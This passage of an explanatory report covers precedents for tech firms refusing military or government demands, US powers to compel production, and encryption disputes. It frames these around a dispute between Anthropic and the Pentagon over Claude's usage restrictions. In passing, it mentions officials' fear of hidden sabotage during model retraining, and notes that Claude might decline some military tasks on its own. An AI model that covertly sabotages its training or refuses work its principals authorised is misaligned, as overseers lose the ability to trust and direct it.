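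In 1977, the public learned that Polaroid's distributor, Frank & Hirsch, had been selling film to the South African government for passbooks, in violation of Polaroid's policy. Polaroid then dropped the distributor and ended all direct sales to the country, but South Africa kept its pass laws until 1986. Before the disclosure, the government had gotten around Polaroid's refusal for about seven years without finding another manufacturer, because Polaroid sold through a middleman and could not easily see where the film went. Anthropic is in roughly the same position when a contractor installs Claude on a classified network.

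### Google and Project Maven

Google's exit from Project Maven is the best-known case in which a technology company's employees got the company to stop working for their own country's military. The contract was worth only a few million dollars over 18 months. In 2018, employees learned that Google's AI was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage. About 4,000 signed a petition against the work, and several resigned.

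On June 1, 2018, Google executives told staff that the company would not renew its Maven contract with the Pentagon. Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019, and it did not promise to avoid other military AI contracts, according to The Intercept (2018). The Pentagon therefore had nine months to find a replacement. Palantir took over, and its Maven work has since grown to $13 billion, The Next Web reported.

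A week after the announcement, Google published a set of AI principles. It promised not to pursue technologies "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). In October it also withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *USA*). The Pentagon canceled JEDI in 2021 and divided its replacement among four companies, including Google, the next year.

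Google dropped its weapons pledge on February 4, 2025. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, compared the new page with earlier screenshots and found that Google had removed the whole passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Google justified the change by saying that "democracies should lead in AI development". AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google's chief executive had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. The timing is suggestive, but Google also had commercial reasons to want defense work, and its competitors were already taking it. EPIC, a privacy group, called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Because Google had made the promise to the public in general, no customer or employee could enforce it.

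### Microsoft's decision to stay

In 2018, Microsoft employees published an open letter asking the company not to bid on the Pentagon's JEDI contract, but it did. They wrote the letter after a Pentagon official said that JEDI was meant to increase the department's "lethality". Data Center Dynamics reported that, according to the letter, many employees did not believe their work should be used for waging war.

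Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in *Technology and the US military* (2018) that the company had worked with the Pentagon for four decades and was proud of it. He accepted that AI weapons raised serious ethical questions, but argued that nobody could expect governments to answer them wisely if the people who knew most about the technology withdrew from the discussion. Axios' *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military* (2018) reported that employees who objected could ask to move to other work. In December, Smith said that Microsoft would give the US military "all the technology we create. Full stop," as MSPoweruser reported.

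Microsoft had won a $480 million Army contract for augmented reality headsets, and in February 2019 employees petitioned the company to cancel it. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, refused, arguing that Microsoft should not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had chosen to protect their freedom.

Smith's argument for staying is sensible, since a supplier that leaves loses any influence over how the military uses its technology. But it gives the company little to bargain with, because a military that knows it will get everything the company makes can ignore the company's advice.

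### Where Google and Microsoft stood in late 2026

In the eight years after Maven, Google came to share Microsoft's position. It was one of the four companies that signed prototype agreements with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025. Documents obtained by The Intercept show that Google agreed to brief the department on adversaries' AI tactics and to run seminars on responsible AI (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. By June, 1.5 million people were using the platform daily, according to Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026).

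On April 27, 2026, Google extended its contract to classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that, under the agreement, Google's AI "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told her that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the contract also required Google to remove technical safeguards that blocked lawful government use.

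Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about a thousand. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' position and that Google had since closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organize. The company could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms and that refusing them carried legal and business risks, as Anthropic's designation two months earlier had shown.

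Some employees resigned, but the contract remained in place. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, left in July after urging stronger restrictions for months, according to Kanchwala in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer there, resigned in October over Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

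Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It officially cited a lack of resources, but the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google could decline that project because it was separate and had an obvious purpose. The April contract gives it no comparable way to keep Gemini out of a lawful weapons program.

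In May 2026, a War Department announcement listed Microsoft alongside Google, SpaceX, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and the start-up Reflection as suppliers of AI to classified networks "for lawful operational use". Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August, and that the dispute with Anthropic had derailed the plan to add Claude.

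### Starlink near Crimea

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, gave Ukraine free terminals for its Starlink internet service after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Ukrainian officials asked Musk to provide coverage near Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, so they could attack the Russian fleet with naval drones. Musk refused because he feared Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. He had no military contract at the time, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023).

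Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off working Starlink coverage. Computing's *Musk 'switched off Starlink in Ukraine over nuclear fears'* reported that Isaacson later corrected this. The Ukrainians had thought that coverage extended to Crimea, but it never had, and Musk declined to enable it. Refusing to extend a service is usually less dangerous than cutting it off, but the Ukrainian commanders did not know that they lacked coverage, so the refusal still affected them in the middle of an operation.

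An adviser to Ukraine's president accused Musk of causing the deaths of civilians and children, according to Snopes (2023). Isaacson thought Musk was probably right about the risk of a major war. Either way, a businessman whom neither Ukrainians nor Americans had elected decided whether an attack could go ahead. Ukraine had no comparable satellite network.

In July 2025, Reuters (2025) reported a more serious allegation, that Musk had ordered Starlink service cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, also in September 2022. Ukrainian officials reportedly made panicked calls to the Pentagon during the outage around Kherson. According to a summary by Semafor (2025), surveillance drones went dark and long-range artillery units struggled to aim. Semafor adds that SpaceX disputed the report. If Reuters is right, a supplier cut off troops in mid-operation, as Michael warned Anthropic might do.

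The US government did not punish SpaceX. The Senate Armed Services Committee opened an inquiry after the Crimea story came out in 2023, and its chairman, Jack Reed, spoke of "serious national-security liability issues" (Fortune (2023)). By then the Pentagon had already contracted with Starlink to continue the service for Ukraine. Frank Kendall, the secretary of the Air Force, concluded that future contracts must explicitly allow the military to use a product in war. The government dealt with its dependence on SpaceX through contracts and went on to buy more from the company.

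### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft promised to give the US military everything it makes, but did not extend that promise to other countries' armed forces. It supplied Israel's Ministry of Defense with software, cloud services and AI services such as translation. In May 2025, the company described this as a "standard commercial relationship", subject to its acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct (Microsoft, 2025).

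On August 6, *The Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of Microsoft workers, had also protested repeatedly against the company's Israeli contracts, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry* (2026). Microsoft ordered an outside inquiry.

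On September 25, Microsoft shut off some of the storage and AI services used by the Israeli military's Unit 8200. Its inquiry had found evidence for parts of a newspaper's account of the unit, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. He said Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, Reuters (2025) reported. One of Anthropic's two red lines was nearly the same, but it covered only surveillance of Americans.

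Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft could enforce its policy because it ran the computers. But it relied on journalists to learn what the customer was doing, and the surveillance probably continued elsewhere. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the report. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to *Guardian* reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Lawfare reported that Israeli officials told local media the unit had expected the cutoff, had backed up its data, and had suffered no damage to its operations. Officials would be unlikely to admit damage, but their account is plausible because the unit had seven weeks' notice.

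The cutoff also affected only one unit's subscriptions and left Microsoft's other Israeli contracts in place. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups asked the company to suspend all business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military and government. Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 and promised stricter reviews before it signs contracts with security agencies, according to Davies and Abraham (2026). The Decoder noted that the investigators never examined the contents of the stored data.

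### The cases compared

| Case | Customer | Who pressed for refusal | Government's response | Substitute | How long the refusal lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 1940 | Britain, through the US government | Henry Ford himself | US canceled the whole order | Packard | Permanent for these engines |
| Dow, 1966–69 | Own government | Students and clergy | Kept buying | Not needed before 1969 | Dow did not refuse |
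| Polaroid, 1970–77 | South Africa | Employees | Bought film through the distributor | Polaroid's own distributor | Tightened in 1977, not reversed |
| Google, 2018 | Own government | Employees | Let the Maven contract end | Palantir | Weapons pledge removed after under seven years |
| Microsoft, 2018–19 | Own government | Employees | Kept buying | Not needed | Microsoft did not refuse |
| SpaceX, 2022 | Ukraine | Musk himself | Ukraine protested; US Senate inquiry | None | One operation |
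| Microsoft, 2025 | Israel | Journalists, employees and rights groups | Moved the data | Backups; Amazon reportedly planned | In force since September 2025 |

Companies were more willing to refuse foreign governments than their own. Google was the only one to turn down its own government's military outright, and it later returned to military work on looser terms. Except in Ukraine, the customer found another supplier or a way around the refusal. The US government did not punish any of these companies for refusing, which makes its treatment of Anthropic a departure. These are only the cases that became public, and companies may have quietly declined many other contracts.

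## Government power to compel production

The US government found another supplier when Ford turned down the Merlin engine order in 1940 and when Google left Project Maven in 2018. It can sometimes compel a company instead, because Congress has repeatedly given presidents the power to make companies accept government orders and, in wartime, to take over the plants of companies that refused.

### Compulsory orders and seizures in two world wars

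Under the National Defense Act of 1916, when the country was at war or war was imminent, the president could order any company to supply the military with anything it usually made or was capable of making. The company had to fill the order before all others, at a price the secretary of war considered reasonable. If it refused, the president could take over its plant for fair compensation, and the people responsible could go to prison for up to three years.

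In late summer 1918, the War Department seized the Smith & Wesson revolver factory in Springfield, Massachusetts. The company was willing to make guns, but it had fired workers for joining a union and then rejected a ruling by the National War Labor Board, which settled labor disputes in war industries. President Woodrow Wilson said the seizure would keep production going and prevent industrial unrest.

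Congress revived compulsory orders and seizures in the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, before the country entered the Second World War. In 1943 the War Labor Disputes Act let the president seize plants where labor disputes threatened the war effort. The government carried out several dozen seizures during the war, mostly after a strike or after an employer rejected a labor ruling. The Navy, however, took over Brewster Aeronautical in 1942 because its managers were failing to deliver aircraft. Hardly any of these owners objected to what the military would do with their products, so the seizures are weak precedents for overriding such an objection.

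Montgomery Ward was a hard case because it was a mail-order and department store company that made almost nothing for the armed forces. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to follow a War Labor Board order to extend a union contract. In April 1944, Roosevelt ordered a takeover of the company's Chicago operations, and two soldiers carried Avery out of his office. The government returned the property within weeks, but the dispute continued, and in December the Army seized Ward stores and warehouses in several cities.

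The government argued that farmers relied on Ward for equipment, and that other employers would ignore the board if Avery could defy it without consequence. A federal judge ruled in January 1945 that the seizure was illegal because the law covered production and Ward's business was distribution. An appeals court reversed the ruling in June by two votes to one. The Army returned the property after the war ended, so the Supreme Court never decided the question.

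### The steel seizure case

The Supreme Court did rule on a seizure seven years later. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized this. Truman relied on his powers as president and commander-in-chief, and argued that a stoppage would endanger troops.

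In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to order the seizure had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave him that power. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes. The government returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

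Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
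3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then "at its lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. He also doubted that the Constitution made the president "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". A president who wanted to compel an AI company to supply the military would therefore need a statute and would have to stay within its limits.

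Federal law still contains a version of the 1916 provision, which applies when war is under way or imminent. It covers "products or materials", and nobody has tested whether that includes an AI model or whether an undeclared war, such as the one with Iran, would trigger it. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with a different statute, the Defense Production Act (DPA).

### How the Defense Production Act works

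Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War. It originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Today's Act therefore gives the president no general power to take over a company or confiscate its product.

The main power to compel production is in Title I of the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, divides this power into two parts. First, the president may require a company to perform defense contracts before its other work, a power the Pentagon uses routinely, including for software. Second, he may require a company to accept contracts it does not want, and may allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary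 or appropriate to promote the national defense. Rozenshtein calls these broader powers largely untested. The government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has hardly used it since.

A priority-rated order is an ordinary government purchase order that also carries a rating, a required delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is for national defense. Most military orders have a "DO" rating, and the most urgent programs have a "DX" rating, which outranks it. The company must put the same rating on orders to its own suppliers, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

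Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company that receives a rated order normally has to accept it. The company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order. It may not charge more, or set different terms, than it would for a comparable ordinary order. If it can't deliver by the required date, it must say so and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may reject the order outright in a few situations, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise:

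- The buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has sold none for two years.
- The buyer is another company that makes the item itself.
- Filling the order would violate another order or rule under the DPA.

Anyone who willfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to a year. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, but the prison term might worry its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied the injunction would be in contempt.

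The Act also protects a company from liability to other customers for anything it does to comply with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Eastern Air Lines sued the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas over jets delivered late during the Vietnam War, when military work took priority. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the protection could cover delays caused by informal government requests as well as formal orders.

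A company can still lose money despite this protection. Chemical companies that made the defoliant Agent Orange said the government had compelled them to produce it under the DPA. They later paid to settle claims by veterans who blamed it for their illnesses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to reimburse the companies.

### An Act close to expiring

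Most of the DPA is temporary. Those provisions were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A stopgap funding bill extended them to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed the bill on September 2, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026). The power to issue rated orders under the DPA, which lapsed for some weeks in late 2025, will lapse again on December 11 unless Congress acts. The section that provides protection from liability is permanent, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

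The House Financial Services Committee approved a five-year extension of the Defense Production Act in April by 41 votes to none. The bill would also limit the president's use of Title I priorities to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Under current law, the president only has to consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He needs further findings, including that a material is scarce and critical, only to control its general distribution in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute's wording is narrower, so a single order for Claude would probably not require them.

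### Ordering the existing model first

Suppose Hegseth had carried out his February 24 threat and the Pentagon had sent Anthropic a rated order for Claude. In the simplest version, the Pentagon would have ordered the model Anthropic already supplies, on the existing terms, but with priority over other customers. If Anthropic had promised a bank the engineers or computing capacity that the Pentagon needed, the bank would have had to wait, and the Defense Production Act would have protected Anthropic if the bank sued.

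Rozenshtein considers this authority well established. Anthropic would have had little reason to resist such an order, since it was already offering to keep supplying Claude. But the usage policy would still apply, so the order would not settle the dispute.

### Ordering the model without contract limits

The Pentagon wanted the red lines removed from the contract. The government's simplest argument is that Claude without the red lines is the same product. The weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, would be identical. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later found that the restrictions were purely contractual, which helped Anthropic in that case but would have hurt it in a dispute over compelled production.

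Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody Claude without them. It told the court that removing limits it considered essential "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But Anthropic had already loosened its policy for the Pentagon and had offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions, so its terms could evidently change without changing the product.

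Anthropic's better argument rests on the regulation that lets a supplier reject a buyer who refuses its regularly established terms of sale. Every version of the Pentagon's usage policy had contained the two red lines, so they were about as established as terms can be in a new industry. The Commerce Department could still direct Anthropic to accept the order, but Hegseth would have needed that department's help, and a court might question whether the Act allows a direction that rewrites the terms.

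The government could then turn to the allocation power, which lets the president set "conditions". Rozenshtein thinks this broad language arguably favors the government, though he quotes Charlie Bullock's view that neither side has "a slam dunk". The history of the power favors the other side, because officials have used it to divide limited supplies between military and civilian buyers. The Pentagon already had enough copies of Claude and wanted permission to use them for two more purposes.

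Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* cites an expert named Dodge, who said the government had never used the Defense Production Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. Agent Orange may be a counterexample to the first claim, depending on what its manufacturers knew about the chemical at the time. There seems to be no precedent for using the law to dictate terms of service.

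### Ordering a different model

Even without the contract clause, Claude might still decline some tasks, so the government could order Anthropic to train a new version without the relevant safeguards. This is the most aggressive demand and the hardest to defend under the Defense Production Act (DPA).

A company can reject a rated order for an item it does not supply, and a retrained model seems to be such an item. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, however, hold that the government can make companies accept orders for products they don't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, disagrees. In a passage Rozenshtein quotes, he writes that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The 1916 Act supports him, because it expressly covered anything a company was capable of producing,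 which shows that Congress could write such a power clearly, and the DPA's wording is less clear.

The government's best reply is that the DPA defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, which could describe training a model. Anthropic would probably invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any vast new executive power. The Supreme Court had recently used it against President Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine may have less force against a statute designed to let the president direct industry, but retraining an AI model to remove its safeguards is very different from filling one order before others. A magistrate judge had also refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, although that case involved the All Writs Act, a weaker basis for compulsion than the DPA.

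An order to train an AI model would also be hard to enforce. A court can check whether a company has delivered 500 engines, but it would struggle to tell whether engineers who objected to a training run had done the work well, and those engineers could resign before the run started.

### Whether the order would compel speech

Anthropic might also have a constitutional defense. The First Amendment stops the government from forcing people to express views they reject, and some lawyers think building a model is a form of expression. The free speech group FIRE and others argued in a joint brief to the California court that the amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards (FIRE, 2026).

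*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026), written when Özden was a law student, gives the most detailed version of the compelled-speech argument. It relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, a long document it writes to set out the values it wants Claude to have. Özden argues that making the company rewrite that document and train a model on the new version would compel it to create an expressive work.

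He prefers this to an argument based on the model's output. If the Pentagon runs the model on its own computers, the output may not be Anthropic's speech, so a court could let the government order a retrained model and take the weights. Focusing on the writing and training avoids that problem.

Özden's argument fits an order to retrain Claude, but he applies it to what the Pentagon actually demanded. He says Anthropic could have satisfied the Pentagon only by rewriting Claude's constitution, whereas the two sides spent three months negotiating contract language. In *303 Creative*, the Supreme Court also did not have to decide what counts as expressive, because both sides agreed that the websites were. A judge might see a model that sorts intelligence reports as a tool rather than as expression. The argument would also protect more than Anthropic's red lines, since Özden accepts that a law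 against training civilian robots to kill people might have to pass the strictest constitutional test.

An order that only removed the contract limits would be harder to describe as compelled speech. *Does the First Amendment Protect Anthropic from Hegseth* suggests that making a company allow uses it doesn't want might qualify, by analogy with *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated some decisions about what to show on social media as protected expression. The government could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) in response. Law schools that opposed the military's policy on gay service members had to admit its recruiters or lose federal funding for their universities, and the Court unanimously held that this requirement regulated what the schools did, not what they said. Allowing a use of software seems closer to admitting a recruiter than to writing a website.

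No court has decided these questions, because Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic and never issued an order. Bullock expected that Anthropic would comply with an order under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and immediately ask a judge to block it. Many companies would give in before going to court. As Baker notes, the mere availability of such a power can be "sufficient leverage" to get a result.

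### Essential and a security risk at once

The threats of compulsion and exclusion can legally coexist, although Amodei had called them contradictory. The DPA does not require the government to trust its supplier, and the statutes that allow exclusion can apply to useful products.

Whether they are consistent in practice depends on what the government orders. The government doesn't have to rely much on Anthropic's good faith if it orders a finished model that the Pentagon has tested and runs on its own machines. But if it orders Anthropic to train a new model, it relies on the company completely, at the stage where hidden sabotage would be easiest. Officials who really feared that Anthropic might tamper with Claude would have had a strong reason not to order the company to train a new model.

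The US District Court for the Northern District of California used the contradiction as evidence of motive, but did not say that the law forbids the government from making both claims. It reasoned that officials who proposed to treat Anthropic as essential, designated it a risk days later and then kept negotiating with it could not have genuinely feared sabotage. By August the government was also discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model in sensitive settings. This evidence is persuasive about what Hegseth and Michael believed. It would be less persuasive against an official who threatened compulsion because he had no substitute and turned to exclusion once he found one.

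### China's duties of assistance

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law. The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect the same year, requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property and services once it has declared a mobilization, but it must pay compensation.

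Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, concludes that American companies may resist defense work or attach conditions to it, while Chinese companies are unlikely to do so and legally cannot. The difference is real, but she slightly overstates it. She says the DPA applies only in times of crisis, but current law has no such limit, though the House bill would add one. The Chinese duties are also limited on paper, since Article 7 applies to intelligence work and does not clearly oblige a company to build a new weapon or train a new model.

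The larger difference is who enforces those limits. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company that thought an order exceeded the law would have no independent court to appeal to. In the United States, by contrast, President Truman returned the seized steel mills to their owners on the day the Supreme Court ruled against him.

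## Government demands over encryption and customer data

A government that invokes the Defense Production Act wants more of what a company makes. Governments have also wanted companies to hand over customers' data, make their products less secure, or keep quiet about what their researchers have found. Most disputes over these demands involve encryption, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it.

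### The NSA and cryptography research in the 1970s

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, had little competition in American cryptography. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year, three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical encryption system based on similar ideas and still widely used on the internet.

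In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. He warned that scientists who discussed cryptography at an upcoming conference might break the arms export rules, which covered technical data on encryption as well as equipment. The NSA said he had written on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyers were more confident that they could defend Martin Hellman, a professor there, than his students, so he presented the students' work himself.

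The NSA had a stronger legal basis for demanding secrecy in patent cases. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, and an applicant who discloses it can go to prison for up to two years. In 1978 the government issued such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and to a group of inventors in Seattle who had designed a voice scrambler. It withdrew both orders within months, after they drew publicity.

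Also in 1978, the Justice Department advised the White House that the government could not constitutionally use the export rules to make researchers get approval before publishing ideas about cryptography. Congress never gave the NSA an equivalent of the atomic energy law, which makes nuclear weapons data secret from the start. Bobby Inman, the agency's director, therefore relied mostly on persuasion. In 1981 an academic panel recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. Davida, a panel member, dissented. Some researchers took part, the agency rarely asked for changes, and public research kept growing.

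### The Clipper chip

By the early 1990s, companies were preparing to sell strong encryption to ordinary customers. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while keeping a way in for the police. The NSA designed it, and it worked as follows:

1. Each chip contained its own permanent key. Two government agencies each held half of a copy.
2. At the start of a call, the phone sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, locked with the chip's permanent key.
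3. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get both halves from the agencies, rebuild the permanent key and unlock the call.

The administration kept use of the Clipper chip voluntary, hoping that government purchases would create a market for it. Export controls limited the sale abroad of strong encryption without government access. AT&T agreed to put the chip in a secure telephone.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the Clipper chip used only a 16-bit checksum to test whether the block of data that let police recover a call's key was genuine. A user could generate random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would still be encrypted, but the police would get a useless key. Civil liberties groups and much of the industry already opposed the chip, and foreign buyers had little reason to want a phone whose keys American agencies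 held. Hardly anyone outside the government bought one, and by 1996 the plan had failed without any company having to defy an order.

### *Bernstein v. United States*

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him that the program counted as a munition under the export rules and that he needed a license. He sued in 1995.

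In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse licenses, had no firm deadline for deciding appeals, and made decisions that judges could not review. The majority did not hold that all software is expressive.

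The appeals court withdrew this opinion a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules and let people publish most encryption source code online after notifying officials. A judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but the withdrawn opinion is not binding precedent, though it is often cited for the idea that code is speech. The opinion also concerned a scientist whom the government had stopped from publishing. Whether the government can make a company write code is a separate question, which Apple raised in 2016.

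### Qwest, Yahoo and Lavabit

Joseph Nacchio, the chief executive of the phone company Qwest, said the NSA made a proposal to him in February 2001 that he considered illegal. In court papers released in 2007, he claimed that the agency denied Qwest a large contract because he refused. His lawyer had earlier said officials also asked for customers' call records after the September 11 attacks. According to the lawyer, Nacchio refused because the officials had neither a warrant nor approval from the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance.

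Nacchio's account is hard to verify. In April 2007 a jury convicted him of insider trading for selling about $52 million of Qwest shares when he knew the company was likely to miss its revenue targets. He received a six-year sentence, which a judge later shortened slightly. Part of his defense was that he had expected revenue from secret government contracts, so he had a strong interest in giving this account. The trial judge restricted the classified evidence he could use, and no court tested his claims about the NSA's request. Qwest may well have refused, but there is no public proof that the agency punished it. In 2008 Congress gave phone companies that had helped with the surveillance immunity from their customers' lawsuits, which removed one of the main legal risks of cooperating.

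A temporary 2007 law let the government collect the communications of people it reasonably believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each one. Yahoo refused to comply with orders under this law and argued in court that they violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The secret surveillance court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008. The government then asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day that would double every week, and Yahoo began to comply in May.

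An appeals court, also sitting in secret, let Yahoo argue for its customers' rights but upheld the orders in August 2008. It held that foreign intelligence surveillance did not require a warrant if the government had adequate safeguards. The court published a redacted opinion in 2009 that did not name Yahoo, so customers could not know that the company had tried to protect them and lost. The public learned of the proposed fines only in 2014.

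Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas, had about 400,000 users. In June 2013 the FBI wanted data about one of them, almost certainly Edward Snowden, who had just leaked NSA documents. When Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, investigators obtained a warrant for the private keys that protected traffic to the whole service. The government promised to look only at its target's data. Levison offered to collect that data himself for a fee, but prosecutors refused, partly because they would have had to rely on him.

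Levison handed over the keys on paper, in type so small that the government called it illegible. A judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied them electronically. He did so after two days, then closed the service on August 8, writing that he had refused to become "complicit in crimes against the American people". An appeals court upheld the penalties in 2014 because he had not properly raised his main legal objections in the lower court. It therefore did not decide whether the government could demand a key that exposed every customer. Closing the service ended Levison's business but stopped the FBI from using the keys on future traffic.

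### What the FBI wanted from Apple

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI recovered Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5C that belonged to the county. The FBI had a warrant and the county's consent to search the phone, but did not know the passcode. Apple had already supplied the phone's online backups, the latest from October 19.

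On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help. She did not tell Apple to break the phone's encryption directly. She told it to provide software that would:

- stop the phone from erasing its data after ten wrong guesses
- let the FBI enter guesses electronically instead of by hand
- remove the delays that the phone's software added between guesses

Each guess would then take about 80 milliseconds, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in under 14 minutes. The FBI could not write this software itself because iPhones accept only system software digitally signed by Apple. The order allowed Apple to make the software run only on Farook's phone and to keep it at an Apple site while the FBI sent guesses remotely.

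### The All Writs Act

The government relied on the All Writs Act, which dates from 1789 and allows federal courts to issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions" that agree with "the usages and principles of law". Judges use it when no other statute tells them how to carry out a lawful decision, such as a search warrant.

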